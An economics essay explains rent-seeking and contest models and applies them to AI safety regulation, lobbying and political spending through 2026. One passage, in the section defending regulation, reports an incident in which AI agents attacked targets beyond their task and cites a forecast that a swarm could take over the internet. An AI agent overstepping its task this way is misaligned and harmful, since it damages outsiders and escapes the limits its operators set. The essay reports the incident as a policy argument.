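# Rent-seeking in AI: lobbying, safety rules and the race to lead

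## What rent-seeking is and how its cost is calculated

Rent-seeking is spending resources, such as money, time and skilled labour, to obtain or keep a privilege without adding matching value for others. A standard example is a steel producer that lobbies for a tariff on foreign steel. The concept came out of the economics of monopoly and trade between 1967 and 1980, mainly through the work of Gordon Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner. They argued that a privilege costs an economy both through the higher prices it allows and through the effort people put into winning it.

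In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, David Henderson gives the example of a worker who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000, and so collects $20,000 of rent. Taken literally, "rent-seeking" would then include asking for a raise. Henderson would prefer the term "privilege seeking", because economists nearly always mean the pursuit of favours from government.

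Companies also chase high returns by inventing things, which economists call profit-seeking. Economists usually place profit-seeking in markets, where it creates new wealth, and rent-seeking in politics, where it moves existing wealth around. The Mercatus Center's *Rent Seeking* does the same, but some cases are harder to classify. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, considers the suggestion that contests for a fixed number of places, such as spots on a professional basketball team, waste the effort of everyone who fails. He answers that the hopefuls get health and fun out of practising, and he doubts that private competition causes much rent-seeking unless government is at the root of it. Patents are also hard to classify, because a patent is a government-granted monopoly whose rent pays for invention. Such cases have to be judged by what the spending produces along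 the way.

### The triangle and the rectangle

Before 1967, economists measured the harm of monopoly by the trades it prevents. Suppose a competitive industry sells 100 units at $1 each, which is also the cost of making each one. A monopolist raises the price to $1.06, and sales fall to 94. Buyers go without six units they valued at more than their cost. On a supply-and-demand diagram, this loss is a triangle with an area of half of 6 cents times 6 units, or 18 cents. Buyers of the other 94 units pay 6 cents more for each, or $5.64 in all, which is a rectangle on the diagram. Because the monopolist gains what these buyers lose, economists treated the $5.64 as a transfer that cost society nothing.

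Estimates of deadweight-loss triangles turned out to be tiny. Arnold Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07% of national product. Tullock opened his 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, by noting that such results were leading younger economists to conclude that tariffs and monopolies hardly mattered.

Tullock replied that firms spend resources to win the transfer shown by the rectangle. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) restates the argument with a firm that faces severe competition and earns almost nothing. The firm would earn $100 without its rivals and can force them out by investing $99, so it makes the investment. The diagram shows a harmless transfer of $100 and the firm's accounts show a profit of $1, but $99 of resources has gone into building the barrier. Tullock cared most about barriers that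 firms obtain from government. He also counted spending by consumers who try to block the monopoly.

Tullock compared rent-seeking to theft. Cowen and Tabarrok's *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking* explains that the thief gains the goods the victim loses, so the remaining cost is the thief's time and tools. If anyone can become a burglar, people do so until burglary pays no better than honest work, at which point the time and tools cost as much as the loot is worth. Victims then spend more on locks, alarms and guard dogs, as Econlib notes. Tollison adds that a lock is a sensible purchase in a town with burglars, and is wasteful only compared with a feasible arrangement under which people would need fewer locks. By the same reasoning, anyone who calls a lobbying budget wasteful should be able to describe a feasible alternative in which the money would be spent on something else.

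### Krueger's import licences

When a government caps imports, each import licence becomes valuable, because its holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic one. Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), gave rent-seeking its name and described how firms compete for these licences. If officials allot them in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity that they will not use. If officials divide them among all applicants, too many importers enter the business, and each is too small to run cheaply. If officials allot them at their own discretion, firms move to the capital, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes. Tollison classes a bribe as a transfer, not a rent-seeking cost. But Krueger argued that official posts that bring in bribes attract people who spend years on education, or wait without work, to get one.

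Her model has a single resource, labour, which can be used for farming, distributing imports or seeking licences. Once imports are capped, distributors earn more than farmers, so people leave the farms to try for a licence. They keep leaving until the average income of distributors and licence-seekers together falls to the farm wage. Imports cannot rise above the cap, so the newcomers add nothing, and the country loses the food they would have grown.

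The model also gives a way to measure this loss. If the farm wage is *w*, the imports require *D* distributors, and there are *S* seekers, then distribution brings in *w*(*D* + *S*). Of this, *wD* is ordinary pay for distributing the imports, and the remaining *wS* is the rent. The seekers would have earned the same amount on the farm, so the rent equals the value of the wasted labour. It somewhat overstates the lost food if each extra farmhand produces less than the last. A tariff that reduced imports by the same amount would cause the ordinary losses of a tariff but leave the seekers on the farms.

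Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 came to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of the national income of 201 billion. Import licences accounted for 10.3 billion of this. She assumed they were worth 75% of their face value, below the 100 to 500% that an Indian government committee had reported. For Turkey in 1968, she had prices for a sample of about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she took the remaining 1,404 million as the value of the licences, about 2.6 times what the goods cost on arrival. Imports were 6% of national income, so applying that ratio to all imports put the rents at about 15% of national income.

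These are estimates of rents. Krueger wrote that they equal the waste if people compete for the licences. She thought competition very likely for prizes of that size but did not measure it. Later writers have been careless with this condition. Tollison, for example, reports that 7% of Indian output "was wasted in rent seeking". Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) rightly calls the figure an upper bound, but gives India's 7.3% as Turkey's. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, estimated 30 to 45% of national product for 1980–81 by also counting controls on capital, goods and labour markets. They too assumed that the whole value of the rents was lost. I would read all of these numbers as upper bounds on the waste.

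### Posner's assumptions

Rent dissipation is the share of a rent's value that competitors together use up in trying to win it. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974), a draft of an article published in 1975, gives conditions under which the share is 100%: anyone may compete for the monopoly; firms keep spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar to the expected value of winning; the price of what they buy, such as lawyers' time, does not rise as they buy more; and firms are risk-neutral. If ten firms then have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, for a total of $1 million. Posner suggested that economists had overlooked this waste because the winner looks very profitable, while most of the waste is spending by the nine losers, which nobody adds up.

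This makes the old estimates much larger. Under Harberger's assumptions, the triangle is about 3% as large as the rectangle, so if the triangle is worth 0.1% of national product, the rectangle is worth 3.3%. Posner distrusted this result because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high profit rates, and firms that spend their monopoly profits on getting the monopoly will show normal profit rates. He used studies of particular industries, such as trucking, air travel and medicine, and estimated that regulation restricting competition cost about a fifth of revenue on average.

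Posner's airline case also shows a weakness in the method. American regulators kept fares above cost, and the airlines competed for passengers by offering better service until their profits fell back to normal. The spending on service used up the rent, but passengers benefited from it, and Posner conceded that the cost was not all waste.

The assumptions can fail in other ways. If good lobbyists are scarce, their fees rise, and part of the rent becomes their income. Cautious firms spend less on a gamble than its expected value. Connections or long-standing position may limit the contest to a few competitors.

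### How much a few competitors spend

Tullock worked out the case of a limited number of competitors in 1980. His model uses a contest success function, a formula that turns each competitor's effort into a chance of winning. In its simplest form, a competitor's chance equals their share of total spending, as in a lottery where every dollar buys a ticket. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) derives the result for a prize of value *V*.

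Suppose one competitor spends *x* and all the others together spend *S*. The expected gain is *Vx*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*. It is greatest when one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *VS*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. If there are *n* equal competitors they all spend the same, so *S* = (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. Putting these in gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² for each competitor, and *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* for all of them together.

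For a prize of 100:

| Competitors | Each spends | Total in Tullock's contest | Expected total if the top spender always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 100 |

Two competitors therefore waste half the prize, and ten come close to Posner's answer. The total also depends on how well money buys influence. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of spending, all the totals for Tullock's contest fall by half, and even an unlimited number of competitors would waste only half the prize. Spending is also lower when competitors value the prize unequally. If there are two competitors and the prize is worth 100 to one and 50 to the other, the basic formula gives a total of 33.3, and the one who values it more has a two-in-three chance of winning.

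The last column of the table describes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins for certain and nobody gets any money back. Competitors have to bid unpredictably, because a rival could top any fixed bid by a cent. With two competitors and a prize of 100, each picks a sum at random between 0 and 100, which averages 50 apiece. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, proved that expected total spending equals the prize for any number of equal, risk-neutral competitors, so two are enough for full dissipation. If the competitors are unequal, with one valuing the prize at 100 and the other at 50, the expected total drops to 37.5.

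So theory alone allows almost any level of waste up to the full value of the prize, and direct measurement is hard because few people who win privileges admit they sought them. Tullock came to think that actual rent-seeking in the United States was far smaller than the prizes would suggest. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, defend his two explanations. The first is that lobbies usually seek a benefit that a whole group will share, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. The second is that voters punish open gifts, so politicians disguise them. In Tullock's example, a government can favour bus drivers more safely by running near-empty buses on pointless routes than by giving them cash. The disguise makes the prize smaller, so lobbies compete less for it, but the empty buses are also wasteful, so low spending on lobbying is weak evidence that a privilege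 causes little waste.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Rent-seekers need someone to grant them a privilege, often a regulator. Regulatory capture means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, by making rules either stricter or weaker. The idea is most closely associated with George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over the entry of new rivals is one of the main things they want from the state. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tullock paradox*, the risk of capture is greatest when an agency has to rely on the firms it regulates for its knowledge of the market.

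Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, described in 1983 how such rules find public support. Baptists want the law to stop liquor sales on Sundays because they believe drinking is wrong. Bootleggers want the same law because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The two groups do not need to meet. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers supply money. A "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition therefore joins people who profit from a rule with people who sincerely believe in it. The bootleggers collect a rent even when the Baptists are sincere, but the rule may still be a good one, because the Baptists may be right about the harm.

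Two disputes about AI involve these ideas. The first is about who gains from the rules. When OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate in 2023 to license powerful AI models, critics saw him as a bootlegger. The licences that the US requires for exports of advanced chips also resemble the import licences Krueger studied. The second dispute is about how much of the money that companies and states spend to lead in AI creates something of value, and how much only decides who gets the prize, as in the contest models that economists have since adapted to AI.

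## Whether AI safety rules protect the leading companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet them. Altman also asked for independent audits and said that new law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing and also favoured an agency, warned that heavy requirements could keep out small developers without making anyone safer.

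### The case that safety rules are a moat

A regulatory moat is a barrier to entry created by rules that established firms can meet more cheaply than newcomers. Critics argue that AI safety rules can create one because some compliance costs are fixed. A safety report takes about as much work for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the cost per customer is far higher for the small developer. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that raises its own costs. If compliance costs the company $10 million a year but the rule drives out a rival that would have taken $50 million of its profit, the rule is worth lobbying for.

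A licence can restrict entry more directly. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argue in Econlib that the capital needed to train a large model already makes entry difficult, and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence. Driving licences have no quota, so nobody earns a rent from holding one, whereas the import licences Krueger studied were valuable because the government capped imports. An AI licence without a quota could still become scarce if the tests were slow, few people were qualified to run them, or officials had wide discretion over who passed.

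Critics also expect the leading companies to shape the details of safety rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that developers can use regulators' dependence on their technical knowledge to define legal categories so that the burden falls on others. Large companies already have lobbying operations, while firms that do not yet exist have no one to represent them. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Bruce Yandle applied his bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to Altman's testimony. Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal for regulation might be altruistic but thought that OpenAI would gain a first-mover advantage by helping to set standards for everyone else. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Yandle worried more that companies would meet regulators and each other so often that they would learn what their competitors were developing and begin to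 act like a cartel.

R Street argues that AI companies have good reason to want protection because their market is so competitive. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. But these figures are also evidence that the leading companies had no effective protection from competition when R Street wrote, so its argument is about what future rules might do.

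### The pacing proposals of 2026

The charge of capture returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an international agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

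Competitors who agree to delay better products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On September 18 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

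The subscribers' complaint makes economic sense, because if every leading lab slows down together, each one saves money without losing its place in the race, and customers wait longer for better models. Amodei presented keeping each lab's position as an advantage of the plan, since developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". American courts treat requests to government more leniently than private agreements. Under a doctrine from a 1961 Supreme Court case, *Noerr*, competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if it would hurt their rivals. Legislation is therefore the safest legal route to a coordinated slowdown, and it is also how most of the privileges in the rent-seeking literature come about.

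In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). This is a case of a regulated company helping to write its own rules.

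Two groups attacked the draft, for opposite reasons. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. In a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced, Sacks wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, described its main provisions:

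- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.
- Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

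Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The two complaints are compatible, because a company that wanted protection from both small rivals and regulators would favour duties that reach many firms but rarely stop a large one. Such duties fit a theory of capture better than strict rules alone would. They also fit an honest attempt to write a bill that Congress might pass, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

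Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, called for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block releases and internal training. The essay also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help to build its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to protect itself would be unlikely to propose those terms.

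Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarised a report by Axios. Whether the charge fits depends on the provision. The waiting period would set back the leading lab most if the rule exempted its followers' weaker models, because the followers could keep working while the leader waited. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland estimated that the waiting period would delay AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and wanted a longer period. Mandatory testing is more open to Sacks's objection, since a small developer would have to pay for it out of much lower revenue.

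### The case for rules that help their backers

Defenders of regulation start from externalities, the costs an activity imposes on outsiders. Amodei's September essay gives the example of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although that forecast is uncertain, the incident shows that a developer's failure can affect outsiders.

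Lawsuits make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion takes a risk that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. Its shareholders would therefore not want to take a precaution costing $1 billion that would remove the danger, even though society should want them to. For harms of this size, liability has to be combined with something else, which is why Amodei also wants regulation.

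R Street would rely on private arrangements instead, such as voluntary standards and insurance. It expects users to abandon providers whose assurances turn out to be worthless. This works reasonably well for harm to customers, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have been the developer's customers, so they cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer provider. R Street also says that safety laws create openings for capture regardless of how large the risks are. This may be true, but R Street cannot show that a rule does more harm than good without considering the size of the risk.

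A rule can enrich its backers and still be justified. If a safety rule prevents $5 billion of expected harm each year and costs the economy $1 billion in compliance, lobbying and lost competition, it is worth having even if incumbents gain another $1 billion from their customers. The critics' best reply is that another rule might prevent the same harm without enriching incumbents. Defenders answer that exempting small firms achieves this. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, takes that approach by varying its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

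### Thresholds and the cost of compliance

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Three existing laws use compute thresholds, but they treat small developers differently.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act (as amended) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year |
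| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations for "systemic risk" duties | None |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller companies that train models above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. The EU presumes that a model above its own compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer must then test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

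A well-funded start-up can already afford to cross the EU's threshold, and more companies will be able to afford to cross California's each year as chips improve and computing costs fall. As a rough estimate, suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A run of 10²⁶, California's threshold, costs $140 million, and one of 10²⁷, which Sacks gives as the scale of leading models, costs $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments.

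Good estimates of compliance costs for frontier developers are scarce. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, a team led by the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated that a new quality management system for "high-risk" products, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher set-up figure is 1.7% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €20 million, and a negligible share for one with sales of €20 billion. Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities probably costs much more.

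Suppose frontier duties cost every covered developer $5 million a year, enough for perhaps a dozen specialists and an outside audit. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 25% for one with sales of $20 million, so critics are right that a fixed cost weighs more on the small company. Under SB 53, however, the small company would be exempt from the heaviest duties. The smallest company subject to all of them would have about $500 million in revenue and would pay 1% of it. The $5 million is also less than 4% of the cost of the training run that brought the company under the law, so it is unlikely to keep a newcomer out.

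If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOPs with no revenue test, however, the company with $20 million in sales could come under the law after a $14 million training run, and compliance would add more than a third to the cost of the run. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks made a similar argument in November, saying that companies with deeper resources could absorb such costs more easily. His objection is strong against a low compute threshold alone, but much weaker against one combined with a revenue test.

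*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes choosing which AI developers to regulate based on the company instead of its models. Its sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper argues that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A training threshold also ignores the gains models can make by using more compute to answer a question. Training compute is hard to count, too, because it is unclear whether to include, for example, the compute used to generate synthetic training data or a failed run that the developer restarts. Companies could exploit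 the counting rules to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit those companies.

A high spending threshold avoids most of these problems. It exempts start-ups, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to reduce the pressure towards market concentration. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rule, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that an evasion would be easy to notice. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. The exemption that protects competition would then also leave some of the danger unregulated.

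### Open-weight models

The conflict is sharpest over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Any company with enough chips can sell access to such a model, and competition among sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running it. This limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for a model of similar quality. A ban on publishing weights would remove that limit. Exempting small firms from the ban would not restore it, because many of them build their products on weights that a larger company paid to train.

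In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this charge against Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He accused them of lobbying to capture the regulation of AI and warned that open AI research would not survive if they succeeded. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, so it too had a stake in how AI was regulated. Sacks has argued that smaller, focused models can put pressure on closed-model providers by offering lower prices and faster responses.

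The case for restricting the publication of model weights is that nobody can undo a release. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or block certain requests. Once a developer has published the weights, people keep copies, and they can train away the model's refusals at low cost. A regulator can therefore reverse a mistaken delay but not a mistaken approval. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) and concluded that some future models may be too dangerous to publish. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found too little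 evidence to determine the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

Current rules and proposals do not generally ban open-weight models. The EU exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Amodei's November plan would let the government block commercial releases of any frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use this power before the weights were published. The court procedure in Anthropic's October draft would help little if the developer could upload the weights before the judge ruled.

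An American ban on publishing model weights would also have limited reach. R1, which R Street cites as evidence of competition, was made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its weights are already on computers around the world. If Americans could still use foreign models, the ban would do little for safety or for the profits of American labs. To have much effect on either, the government would have to control who may possess or run a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such controls are conceivable if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they warn of serious risks to personal liberty and doubt the controls would work without international coordination. They have more confidence in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would also help against foreign models and would not keep new companies out of the market.

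### Where the two sides part

Much of the public argument is about motive. When *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presented the labs' requests for regulation as a confession that they did not trust themselves, *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) suggested that the labs might simply want to block new competitors. Opponents of regulation also have interests, since investors in start-ups and companies that build on open weights gain from light rules. Whatever a company's motives, a rule it drafts or supports could shut out its rivals or prevent a disaster.

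One disagreement is over how much safety rules burden a company deciding whether to train its first frontier model. Disclosure duties with a $500 million revenue test add little to that company's costs, but a discretionary licence or a shortage of approved evaluators could stop it altogether. If safety rules were protecting the leading companies, other developers would keep their models just below the thresholds, sell themselves to larger labs or give up on frontier training, and would name compliance as the reason. Such evidence would be more useful than the list of companies that supported the bill.

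The other disagreement is about whether the harm is real and whether anything else already makes developers pay for it. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophic harm from AI is negligible will see even a cheap rule as a waste, and any gain to incumbents as a further drawback. Someone who accepts a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, most of which lawsuits could not recover, would tolerate a fairly large advantage for incumbents to prevent it, but should still prefer an equally effective rule that gives incumbents less of an advantage.

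## What AI companies spend on politics and what they ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The three companies' combined totals include spending on opposite sides of the same issue. For example, Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia wants looser ones.

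Far more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The recipients include super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and nonprofits that do not have to name their donors.

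### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Public First, set up months later to oppose it, wants binding safety rules for the leading labs. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. A gift that pays for a group's policy work can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

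| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for and against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Main request | One federal law, light regulation | Binding rules for frontier labs |
| Results in November 2026 | Lost all three competitive races it entered | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

The spending figures come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses federal filings up to November 11. Gage gives $27.9 million for the light-regulation side and $44.4 million for its opponents, but the opponents' total includes groups that draw on teachers' unions and tech workers. The $27.9 million equals what PaidForPolitics lists as spending in support of candidates, so it may leave out the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent on attacks.

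Win rates are a poor guide to what the money achieved, because a network can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. CNBC reported that, by July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the November election, so Public First's better record with Democrats may owe little to its money.

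The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Public First spent $15.0 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. Much of this money offset the other side's, as in Tullock's contest. If Tullock's basic formula described the race, the value each side put on winning would equal total spending squared, divided by the rival's spending. That would be about $66 million for Public First (23.2²/8.2) and about $36 million for Leading the Future (23.2²/15.0).

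The race fits the formula badly. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without keeping an AI safety supporter out of the seat. The networks were probably also thinking of legislators elsewhere, because defeating Bores was worth more than one vote in Congress if it would frighten them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the defeat of lawmakers who push tougher rules as one of the industry's aims.

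### Buying a favour or paying off a threat

Fred McChesney, an economist and law professor, argued in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) that companies spend money on politics to keep what they already have, as well as to gain privileges. Critics often attribute political spending to the second motive. In what McChesney called rent extraction, a politician threatens a costly rule, the company donates or lobbies, and the politician drops the threat. American legislators call a bill introduced for this purpose a "milker bill". The company ends up no richer than before the threat, but its spending looks the same as spending to win a monopoly.

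Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress, and about half aim to reduce harms, according to a count that POGO cites. AI companies would lobby more as such bills multiplied whether they were seeking rents or defending themselves, so their requests are better evidence of which they are doing than their budgets are. Suppose a state law costs a developer $5 million a year. If the law achieves nothing, lobbying to repeal it spares the developer a wasted expense. If the law prevents $50 million of harm to outsiders, repealing it saves the developer $5 million but exposes outsiders to that harm, and the saving is much closer to a rent. The same test applies to Public First's requests for stricter rules.

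The amount of spending also doesn't show how large the rent is. Campaign Legal Center puts the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. A law that raised their combined value by 1% would be worth almost $20 billion, about 110 times the $180 million in political gifts. In Tullock's basic contest, two equal competitors for a $20 billion prize would spend $5 billion each.

Economists call this shortfall the Tullock puzzle, after Tullock, who noticed it. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, and that donations have little effect on how legislators vote. That motive fits someone who gives $50 to a candidate better than it fits an investor who gives $25 million to a single-issue group.

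Another possible reason for the low spending is that the money put voters off. Stan reported that Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and one group, Guardrails Alliance, campaigned to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, though it says it is saving the money for 2028. If another advertisement would lose a candidate votes, a donor should stop spending however large the rent at stake, so low spending is compatible with a large rent or with none.

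### Influence without large budgets

Companies can also shape policy by supplying officials with ideas and information, which costs little. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US rules. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. Seven mentioned industry figures' status among policymakers, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

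The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. This differs from the charge that leading labs want strict rules to keep out competitors. The interviews are evidence of what informed people saw and worried about. The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, but they don't measure how much it changed any law. The interviews suggest that a search for capture should cover bills that failed or lost their main provisions as well as rules that passed.

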